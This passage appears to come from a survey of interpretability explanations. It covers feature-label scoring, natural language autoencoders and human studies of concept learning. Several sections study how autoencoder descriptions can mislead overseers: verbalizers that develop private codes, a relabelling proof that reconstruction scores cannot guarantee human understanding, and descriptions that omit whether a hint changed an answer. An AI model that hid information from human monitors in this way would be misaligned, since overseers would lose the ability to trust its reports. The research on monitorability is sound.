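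These results fit the 2c condition, and so does Voita and Titov's comparison of real and random tags, which was stable across ten similar probes. The order of explanations should hold when the gaps in length are large and the receivers are similar. But two labels for one feature, or two dictionaries of nearly equal quality, differ much less in length, and the receivers in the four views are much less alike.

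### Re-scoring the same explanations

The most direct test would be to state what each of several receivers already has, then measure a set of published explanations in bits for each receiver. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is probably *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), which re-examines scores that language models gave to feature labels. Its scores are accuracies and correlations rather than bits.

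Part of the data comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels for SAE features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had scored the same labels for 500 GPT-2 features on the same passages, by judging whether the marked words in each passage fitted the label. Gemini's average accuracy was 0.864 and Llama's was 0.812, so the average score depends on the receiver.

The two models also seem to have responded to different cues. In most passages where a feature fires, it fires most strongly on the middle word. When the middle word was unmarked, Gemini accepted correct markings 24 percentage points less often, but Llama only about 4 points less often. These passages may also have been harder to judge. A label can therefore get different scores from two receivers for reasons unrelated to its content. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marked words scored 0.969 when given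 the number of marks in the wrong passages.

Chen also re-scored a published comparison of two SAE dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Paulo and colleagues had scored the dictionary with about 131,000 features at 0.76 and the one with about 16,000 at 0.73. When Chen scored newly built test items with a copy of Llama 3.1 70B, the smaller dictionary scored 0.025 higher, which is within the margin of error. Because the test items were new, even a clear reversal would not have shown that the receiver caused it. Chen concludes that the published rankings have not been shown to be wrong.

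Rankings can also change when the receiver stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini Flash as the only scoring model and varied other parts of the procedure, for about 250 features in each of two language models. For three of the four scores, the ten best features on two random draws of example passages overlapped little or no more than expected by chance. Rewording the labels made much less difference. In the larger model, the overlap after rewording was about 44 times the chance level for two of the scores. The average score over all features usually stayed stable, so looking only at averages would hide these changes in ranking.

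If a study replaced one receiver with another and the explanations changed order, the change might therefore be only noise. Van der Ben and colleagues say they did not vary the scoring model, so their results provide a baseline for such a study but don't show whether the receiver matters. A convincing study would score the same equally faithful explanations several times with each receiver, using new passages each time. The choice of receiver matters if the order changes more often between receivers than between repeated runs with one receiver.

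## Can a model receiver stand in for a human one?

Replacing one language model with another can change an explanation's score, and people differ from both models far more than the models differ from each other. Researchers still use model receivers to grade text meant for people. A model can be a good substitute without understanding the text exactly as a person does, as long as it ranks explanations the way people would. This agreement is most doubtful for a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose reconstructor and verbalizer are trained together.

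### The relabelling proof

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will understand the text correctly. The proof starts with any NLA and a list that gives every possible text exactly one replacement, with no replacement used twice. A simple list might swap the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. The verbalizer now writes its description as before, but replaces it according to the list. The reconstructor first looks up the original text and then reads that. It therefore produces the same activation as it did before the change. With V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and σ for the list,

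(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where the step on the right of each ∘ comes first. The fraction of variance explained stays the same, and so does any other score that compares only the original activation with its reconstruction. But a person who reads the new text learns that a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. If the list is random, the person does no better than with a description of some unrelated text.

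A list that swaps words of equal length also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so choosing the shortest description would not help either. The list would take up little room in the receiver. A random reordering of GPT-2's whole vocabulary takes about 712,000 bits to write down, while the reconstructor for Gemma-3-27B holds about 144 billion bits. The list would be part of the shared background, which isn't counted in the explanation's length.

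The proof concerns what the score can guarantee, and trained NLAs may behave much better. Denamganaï notes that trained NLAs that reconstruct better may still be more useful to other receivers. The warm start and the penalty for departing from the reference model's wording also make a wholesale relabelling very unlikely, but they give less protection where the reference model is unsure of a detail. If it considers "Monday" and "Tuesday" equally likely, a verbalizer that always writes the wrong day incurs a penalty of only 1 bit.

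### How many claims affect the score

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much the score of a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B depends on individual claims. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction became worse. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the match with the wrong activation and 1 is a perfect match. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

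These shares are lower bounds, because the reconstruction reacts weakly even to information that the activation certainly contains. In a related check, Dingeto's method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 8%, which is still low. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the text's general subject and very little on the specific facts.

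The verbalizer is only part of the problem. A linear probe on the same activations was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject, so many of the facts may be missing from the activations. But the verbalizer still writes confident specifics, and a person can't tell which of them came from the activation.

Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Both raised the reward without improving the results of the separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

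### Private codes

A false claim can also affect the reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "the seller comes from Lisbon" whenever the price is high. The reconstructor learns to read "Lisbon" as a private code for a high price, while a person learns something false about the seller and nothing about the price.

To look for such codes, Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts made by filling the slots of a template, so that the true content of every activation was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the slots these codes used, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a slot whose value came later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have contained that value.

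Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, which they would not have done if the new reconstructor were just less accurate. This is strong evidence that ordinary NLA training can produce private codes, but the models were tiny and the texts had only a few slots.

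Denamganaï looked for a private code in the released Qwen NLA by having another model reword its descriptions. A typical rewording moved the reconstruction by 2% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the description's words moved it by 15%. The pair therefore seems to use words mostly in their ordinary senses, though it relies somewhat on their order. About 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

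### True accounts and false ones

A person who oversees a model has to tell a true statement about it from a false one that sounds just as plausible. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation's topic, its style, and what the user and the assistant did. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. One true account mentioned a "reality-shifting adventure", which a false version changed to a "time-traveling adventure".

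Each receiver had to pick out the true account using the NLA's description of a single activation from the end of the conversation. In an easier version of the test, the wrong accounts accurately described other conversations, so the receiver only had to recognise which conversation the activation came from.

Some receivers can guess the true account from its style alone. Denamganaï therefore also gave each receiver a description from a different conversation, and used the result as a baseline:

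gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A DeepSeek model that read the Qwen descriptions scored 0.615, against a baseline of 0.563. Its gain was 12% of the possible improvement over the baseline (0.052/0.437). The table shows the gains for Qwen. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account so that a receiver could not recognise it by its phrasing.

| Receiver and what it read | Right conversation | True account | True account, reworded |
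|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, full transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| DeepSeek, NLA description | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, NLA description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA description | 64% | 18% | 7% |

The descriptions let the receiver recognise a conversation but add little when it has to separate true claims about the conversation from false ones. DeepSeek gained about twice as much from Gemma's descriptions, around 25%, still far below its gain from the transcript. The two reconstructors seem to have relied on the phrasing of the true account, since their gains after rewording were indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's gain did not depend on the phrasing. With so few conversations, however, the differences between DeepSeek and the reconstructors were not significant.

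Private codes do not explain the poor results, because both NLAs did badly at telling true accounts from false ones and only Gemma's apparently had a code. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, although the difference reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. Qwen's reconstructor did no better with Qwen's descriptions than Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with them.

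The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair to the NLAs. Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a model with the transcript had already rejected, so another model with the transcript was bound to do well. A single activation also cannot hold every detail of a conversation. A linear probe on the activation gained only 17%, and 5% after rewording, so much of the missing detail was probably lost before the verbalizer wrote anything. More importantly for the comparison with people, every receiver in the test was a model, with DeepSeek in place of the human overseer. The results show that a capable model did poorly with the descriptions, but a person might do better or worse.

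### A hint that the descriptions leave out

Anyone who has the transcript can check claims about the conversation without an NLA. The NLA would be more useful for facts about the model's processing that the transcript does not reveal. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had changed a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. In half of the selected cases the hint had changed the answer, and in the other half it agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint.

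The activation just before the answer contained some of this information. Given one case where the hint mattered and one where it didn't, a linear probe correctly picked the first 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% of the time for Gemma. Denamganaï chose this position because the probe worked best there out of nine candidates, so the figures for Qwen are probably a little too high. But none of the more than 1,000 descriptions at this position mentioned a hint, and no receiver that read them gained more than 8%.

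Descriptions of Qwen's activations at the end of the hint mentioned the hint's content whether or not the hint later changed the answer. A person who read them would therefore know that the prompt contained a hint, but not whether it had changed the answer.

### Useful descriptions with false claims

Confabulation is invented detail in otherwise fluent text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured it separately from usefulness in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model that read only the NLAs' descriptions answered questions about the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When the same model compared the descriptions with the source text, it found 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted.

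One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text gives somebody's real name, but the names it gives are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". This is enough to recognise the passage and predict how it continues, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know the singer's real name.

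Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three models and followed them over time. As the reconstructions improved, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the original NLA study, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the researchers expected training to reduce confabulation, but the rate stayed flat.

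Yet the descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired each text with a very similar one that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and compared their descriptions. The right description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong description did at the start of training, and roughly three to eleven times as probable a few hundred steps later. DeepSeek had never trained with these NLAs, so this information was not in a private code. But a model may be better than a person at using the clues in a description while ignoring its false details, and nobody has tested whether people benefit in the same way.

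Denamganaï cites figures for the NLA, mentioned earlier, that started from deliberately false summaries. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, but a model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible. For the normal NLA, training had lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%. Researchers comparing the two by reconstruction alone would have thought them almost equally good.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows this to north or south is informative, but the average of north and south is the same as the average of all four, so the best guess does not improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the verbalizer for text that helps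 remove the noise. Overall usefulness stayed similar. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a third open model, but most claims were still unsupported.

### Identifying without explaining

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a reconstructor and a person need different things from a description. One of its examples describes a state that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. A person cares more about the claim about what the model is doing. If that claim were false but didn't move the reconstruction further from the target, the score would be just as high.

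The paper contrasts reconstruction scores with tests that intervene in the network. Researchers had found a feature for Texas that became active when a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This experiment could have shown that the explanation was wrong. A reconstruction score does not depend on how the model would respond to such a change.

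One objection is that the words about the model's reasoning do have an effect. In one of Anthropic's case studies, researchers used the same method as for the rabbit poem to change "rewarded" to "penalized" in "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's answers changed accordingly. The paper argues that the new word merely pointed to a different activation, and that the experiment doesn't establish whether the state is a belief, an instruction or something else. That is fair, but the result is still some evidence that the reconstructor used the ordinary meaning of "penalized", as a person would. The paper recommends this kind of edit as a check that takes little effort. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can test the claim on the model's behaviour.

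The argument is therefore convincing about what can be proved from the score, but less convincing about how often descriptions of a model's reasoning are wrong. The original NLA study measured the effect of true and false claims only for claims about the input text, so there is no comparable figure for claims about reasoning.

### Simulators that bypass explanations

A simulator is a more promising substitute for a person, because it usually has no shared training with the model that wrote the explanation. But it may predict well without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied simulators that predict the output of a text classifier, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The simulator receives an explanation of how the classifier works and then predicts its answers for new texts. A good explanation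 should help the simulator predict the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the simulator scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On those datasets, it must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly. This held for three kinds of explanation and for three of the four language models tested as simulators, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

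The content of the explanation often made little difference to the simulator's score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against a dentist. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both. Someone who wanted to know how the classifier recognises dentists would surely not find the two equally helpful.

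Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" is meant to stop the simulator from doing the classification itself, but it also rewards explanations for revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only named the class. It scored higher than every real method, because it let the simulator match "Class_0" to "surgeon". Chen's word-counting rule had exposed a similar flaw in the scoring of feature labels.

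Poché and colleagues say they have not shown that simulators ignore explanations altogether. The explanations may have contained little new information, and they helped most on a harder task, distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance. People could take the same shortcut, since anyone who knows what a dentist does can guess the profession from a biography. The test itself is therefore partly at fault. Replacing a person with a simulator becomes a problem when the simulator can draw on more knowledge of the subject than the person can. For example, a language model may be able to predict how a classifier sorts rare diseases without an explanation, while a patient would need one. The simulator's results would then understate the value of the explanations that help the patient most.

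### Agreement between models and people

Few studies compare models with people directly, and most of the comparisons are encouraging only for simple judgments. The best model-based score for feature labels has a correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in those ratings. People also disagree with one another, so model error probably doesn't explain all of the rest. A researcher could reasonably use such a score to discard the worst of a million labels, but not to choose between two good ones.

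In Anthropic's checks for whether Claude recognises a test, researchers and a model agreed much more often, on 97% of descriptions. The question was yes-or-no, and both judged what the text contained rather than whether it was true. Machine-only synonyms such as "lack" are at the other extreme, because only models understand them. Two language models responded to "lack", so testing an explanation on a second model is not enough to rule out such wording.

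### Replies from the defenders

NLA researchers accept many of these criticisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never claimed that a good reconstruction makes a description true. They also tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, and found little sign of them. Denamganaï cites a finding by Audrey Anurin that an independent receiver, a reconstructor for one model, can use descriptions written for another, though this loses roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement that reinforcement learning had brought. This makes it unlikely that the descriptions are mostly in code, but an independent receiver can still recover the right activation from false claims.

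Another reply is that people should read descriptions for recurring themes and not rely on single details. The evidence supports this advice. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. In Denamganaï's results, receivers could likewise recognise the conversation but not the true account of it. The advice helps less when the important fact is a detail, such as whether a hint changed an answer.

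Researchers can also check what an NLA suggests by other means, as Anthropic did when descriptions mentioning Russian led it to faulty training data. The NLA then only has to supply a good hypothesis, so it doesn't matter much whether its score reflects human understanding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this independent check is missing where people need it most. If a model in ordinary use has a hidden motive, nobody has a record of that motive to compare with the description.

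Dingeto proposes to create such a check in advance by training the model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time with this training and 82% without it. The method covers only facts chosen beforehand, and someone who suspects a hidden motive may not know which facts to choose.

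### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would give people and models the same explanations and ask them the same questions. Denamganaï's accounts would be suitable, because we know which ones are true. One group of people would read the right description for each conversation, and another would read a description from a different conversation. The independent model and the NLA's own reconstructor would do the same task.

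Such a study would be feasible. Suppose people chose between two accounts, and the right description raised their success rate from 56.3% to 61.5%, as it did for DeepSeek's score. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 1,400 choices per group. At a minute per choice, both groups together would need about 47 hours, or somewhat more because choices about the same conversation are not independent.

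To show that a model can replace people, the study would have to include several NLAs, or several versions of one NLA from different stages of training. A model receiver is a good substitute if it ranks them as people do. The results of Lek and colleagues suggest where the rankings might differ, because later versions contain more usable information but also more false claims. If people did better with the later versions, as DeepSeek did, the false claims would matter less than they seem to. If people did worse, improving an NLA for a model receiver would make it worse for human ones.

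Claims about a model's reasoning need a different test, because nobody can find the right answer in the transcript. Denamganaï suggests leaving the transcript unchanged and altering the model's activations to give it a different persona. Researchers would first have to confirm, from the model's later behaviour, that the alteration had produced the intended persona. They would then know which state the model was in, while a receiver with only the transcript could do no better than chance. Any success above chance would have to come from the description, and the study could measure it for both people and models.

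## Are shorter explanations easier for people to understand?

Compression alone doesn't ensure that an explanation is easy to understand, although researchers who pick the shortest explanation usually hope that people will also find it the easiest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand. Whether minimising bits produces that kind is partly a mathematical question about what a code must be like for shorter messages to be easier to understand, and partly a question about people, which experiments can test.

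### When compression helps a person

The fullest theory of the link comes from Gauderis and colleagues, who describe a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires. They prove that the two costs introduced earlier, for describing this diagram and for connecting its parts to a person's concepts, together set an upper limit:

length of the explanation ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost

Someone with a full description of the diagram and instructions for putting each part into human terms can work out the explanation. Sending both is therefore one way to send the explanation, and the shortest way can't take more bits than that.

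Gauderis and colleagues calculate how many bits are needed to represent a small network that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter uses 8 bits, and each part or wire in the diagram uses 16.

| Diagram | Bits for the wiring | Bits for the parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large part | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
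| Separate animal and colour parts | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Separating the two parts saves 80 bits. The *parsimony criterion* requires this saving to outweigh any increase in the bits a person needs to interpret the explanation. Interpreting the separate parts could therefore take up to 80 more bits, or about five words at 15.6 bits each, before the change did any harm. Gauderis and colleagues say that the separate parts take no more bits to interpret, which is plausible because a part that deals only with colour is easy to label. But they warn that other compressions may fail the criterion, for example by replacing linear parts with nonlinear ones that are harder to match to human concepts.

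The criterion compares the sums on the right-hand side of the inequality, which are only upper limits on the length of the shortest explanation. Those limits could fall while the shortest explanation grew from, say, 300 bits to 350, as long as both lengths were below their limits. A compression that meets the criterion may therefore make the explanation longer.

Splitting a network into simple parts can also leave too many of them. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function splits into a number of small parts that grows only polynomially. This rules out exponential growth, but there can still be more parts than a person can understand. If the number of parts equalled the square of the number of inputs, even this small network would have 4,096 parts.

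### A condition that assumes the answer

The proof mentioned earlier, that reducing the representation cost can always improve the explanation, requires a code that ranks networks as the person would. Gauderis and colleagues call such a code *comonotonic*. If it makes one version of a network no longer than another, the person's interpretation cost for that version is no higher either, so compression always meets the parsimony criterion.

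The proof is correct, but it assumes the claim in dispute. Anyone who doubts that shorter descriptions are easier for people will also doubt that a given code is comonotonic. Whether a code meets this condition also depends on the person. A code that ranks the sailing concept ahead of the spelling rule meets it for the sailor but not for the novice.

Gauderis and colleagues justify the condition with the weak form of *explanatory optimism*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence. They argue that a network often solves a task using regularities that people have concepts for, and that compression removes everything else, so what remains should be understandable. For this reason, they recommend codes that favour sparse representations.

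Even if the conjecture is true, we can infer little from it about which explanations are easy. In the strong form of the conjecture, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have enough time, memory devices and other cognitive tools, and good, concise explanations. They compare the conjecture to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other, however slowly. Someone who could eventually understand both a short explanation and a long one might still find the long one much easier.

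Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism, and that a comonotonic code only makes the assumption explicit. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, a search with such a code will find no successful compression, which will show that the optimism was misplaced. They add that researchers who don't believe the conjecture can treat it as a hope, since a false hope only makes the code longer than necessary.

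The reply's logic is fair, and an explicit assumption is easier to examine than a hidden one. But the warning works only if the code is comonotonic. Suppose a researcher rewards sparsity, and people find the sparser version of some network harder to follow. That version will then count as a successful compression, and the researcher won't be able to detect the problem from the number of bits. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple code in their own example is not comonotonic, and they report no tests on people.

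### Short messages that take long to decode

A code can match a person's concepts and still leave out the work of decoding. For receivers with limited computing power, Gauderis and colleagues point to *epiplexity*, a measure introduced by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It starts from the two-part code but admits only programs that run within a time limit T. For data X, the receiver uses the program P that minimises

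length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term, epiplexity, is the amount of structure this receiver can extract from the data. The second is the number of bits that still look random to the receiver. Raising the time limit cannot increase the total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the epiplexity can go up or down.

One example uses a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so 8 bits are enough to state the whole rule. Under rule 54, patterns form that travel along the row and collide. A receiver with plenty of computing power can predict a distant future row by applying the rule repeatedly. A receiver with less has to learn the patterns and what happens when they meet, which takes a much longer description.

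Finzi and colleagues tested this by training networks either to predict the final row directly or to write out the rows in between first. With limited computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description. Its epiplexity rose with the computing budget, probably because the network was learning more patterns and collisions. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows in between did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the simple rule.

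A person with a pencil is like the weaker receiver. Applying the 8-bit rule by hand to a row of 64 cells for 48 steps, the size Finzi and colleagues use in a related experiment, requires 3,072 updates, or about 51 minutes at one per second. Someone who wants a quick prediction may prefer a page about the patterns, although it is far longer and less exact than the rule.

The receivers in these experiments were neural networks, so the results don't show which description people would find easier. Finzi and colleagues also consider the sudden drop unusual. They expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data. Still, the example refutes the general claim that the shortest explanation is the most useful for a receiver with little time.

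### Concepts with short formulas

The best-known psychological evidence for short descriptions comes from Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He asked 215 people to learn invented species of amoeba that differed in three or four features, such as whether their nuclei were large or small. For 10 to 20 seconds, participants saw every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of the species. They then classified each one from memory.

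Feldman measured the complexity of a species by the number of feature terms in the shortest logical formula for it. "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", which has one term. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter equivalent, so it has four terms. Across 41 types of species, people made more mistakes when the shortest formula was longer. For the six types with three features and four members, the formulas have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 terms. These lengths match the order of difficulty Shepard and colleagues found in 1961.

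Accuracy also depended on which group of amoebas counted as the species. People did better when it was the smaller group, although the shortest formula has the same number of terms either way. Together, formula length and the size of the species group explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but said it covered a restricted kind of concept, and asked how far it would generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it to categories defined on two dimensions, including very irregular ones, and found that description length again accounted well for what people learned.

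Participants in these experiments had to discover the rule from examples instead of reading an explanation of it. The results are therefore good evidence that rules with short descriptions are easier to find, but they don't show that a shorter text about the same rule is easier to follow.

### Training that reverses the order

The length of a formula also depends on which symbols it may use. *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought* (Tano, Romano and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can acquire a new symbol during an experiment. The 44 participants learned which of 16 objects, each with a different combination of coloured lights, belonged to a category. One group trained on categories that depended on "exactly one of" two or three lights, or on a similar rule. The other group trained on categories that can be described briefly with "and" and "or". Both groups then learned the same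 two test categories.

| | Green, and exactly one of blue and red | Green, and at least one of blue and red |
|---|---|---|
| Formula length with a symbol for "exactly one" | 5 | 5 |
| Formula length without it | 9 | 5 |
| Learning time after training on "exactly one" | 111 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Learning time after the other training | 214 seconds | 76 seconds |

(The colours are examples, since they changed from one category to the next.) The group that had trained on "exactly one" learned the first category in about half the time the other group needed, but took almost twice as long over the second. A session that lasted 21 minutes on average was therefore enough to reverse which category was easier.

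Counting symbols doesn't fully explain the result. With a symbol for "exactly one", both formulas have a length of 5, but the trained group was faster on the first category. Tano and colleagues explain this with a model in which a symbol becomes more probable the more useful it has been. More probable symbols have shorter codewords, so the trained group's code would give the first category a shorter description. The trained group's difference in speed between the categories was fairly small compared with the margin of error, but the contrast between the two groups was clear.

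The study by Tano and colleagues is the closest experimental counterpart to the sailor and the novice. Description length helped predict how difficult the categories were, but only when the researchers calculated it from each group's own background.

### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people read explanations in the form of rules for an imaginary machine-learning system that recommended food or medicine for aliens, a subject on which nobody has background knowledge. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change whether a recommendation was correct.

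Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take very long on any question. They varied the explanations in several ways, with the following average effects on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Each additional new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
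| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 seconds | 13 seconds |

Going from 2 lines to 10 thus added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. (The effect of line count was statistically significant in only one of the two subjects after a correction for multiple tests. The text names the food rules, but the table gives stronger evidence for the medicine rules.)

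The effect of naming is the most relevant to description length, because defining a concept once and then referring to it by name can shorten a long explanation. Lage and colleagues found that people were faster when the rules spelled the concept out at each use. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may have made the text harder to scan. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports an earlier round of this work, also found that people were slower with named concepts.

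New terms may still help in other cases. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and every question involved a new alien, so participants had to read the definition but had little chance to benefit from it. The result fits the earlier calculation for the bank's customers, who get only one letter each. It doesn't show what would happen to a research team that used the same dictionary of features for a year.

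The type of question also affected response time more than the number of lines did. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed situation would affect the recommendation than to choose a recommendation. Adding eight lines to the explanation slowed them by less than that. People were also less accurate on the questions about changed situations.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

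An explanation that makes a model easier to predict may not help people notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, in which participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the model's prediction. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were identical on ordinary apartments.

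The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including some who had no model. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even those who saw no workings. This supports the idea that short explanations are easier to understand, because both displays were completely faithful to their models and differed mainly in the number of features a person had to combine.

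However, people with the short, visible model did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Visible workings also made one kind of mistake harder to notice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same results.

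Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw a model, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of visible workings almost disappeared. The slightly longer display helped people more than the shorter one because the added words drew attention to the unusual apartments.

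In a smaller study, the format of an AI explanation also affected how much mental effort doctors reported but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes the experiment, in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with an AI system. Decision trees required the least effort and flowcharts the most, while highlighted text earned the most trust. The format also affected how long the clinicians took. The sample was too small to rule out an effect on accuracy.

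### Help that hinders experts

Teachers have long known that beginners need more explanation than experts. Help meant for beginners can even make experts do worse, which is called the *expertise reversal effect*. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues. Some participants read extracts from Shakespeare's plays, and others read the same extracts with a modern English translation and explanatory notes after each line. Novices learned more from the longer version, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

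Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues covered 176 measurements from 60 studies with almost 6,000 people.

Part of the effect fits the idea of shared background. Novices don't know the vocabulary, so the translation gives them information that the original leaves out and experts already have. But description length doesn't predict how much the extra text will hinder experts. An expert can guess most of the translation from the original, so an ideal code would send it in very few bits. That doesn't make it quicker to read, because people receive explanations as words and diagrams, and the expert still has to read or skip the extra words.

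The same could happen with explanations of neural networks. A researcher who has worked with a dictionary of features for months may want only the list of active features, while a newcomer needs labels and examples. Adding labels and examples to every explanation might help the newcomer but slow the researcher down. The Shakespeare experiment makes this likely, but it concerned literature and does not show how large the effect would be for circuits or features.

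### Testing explanations of networks on people

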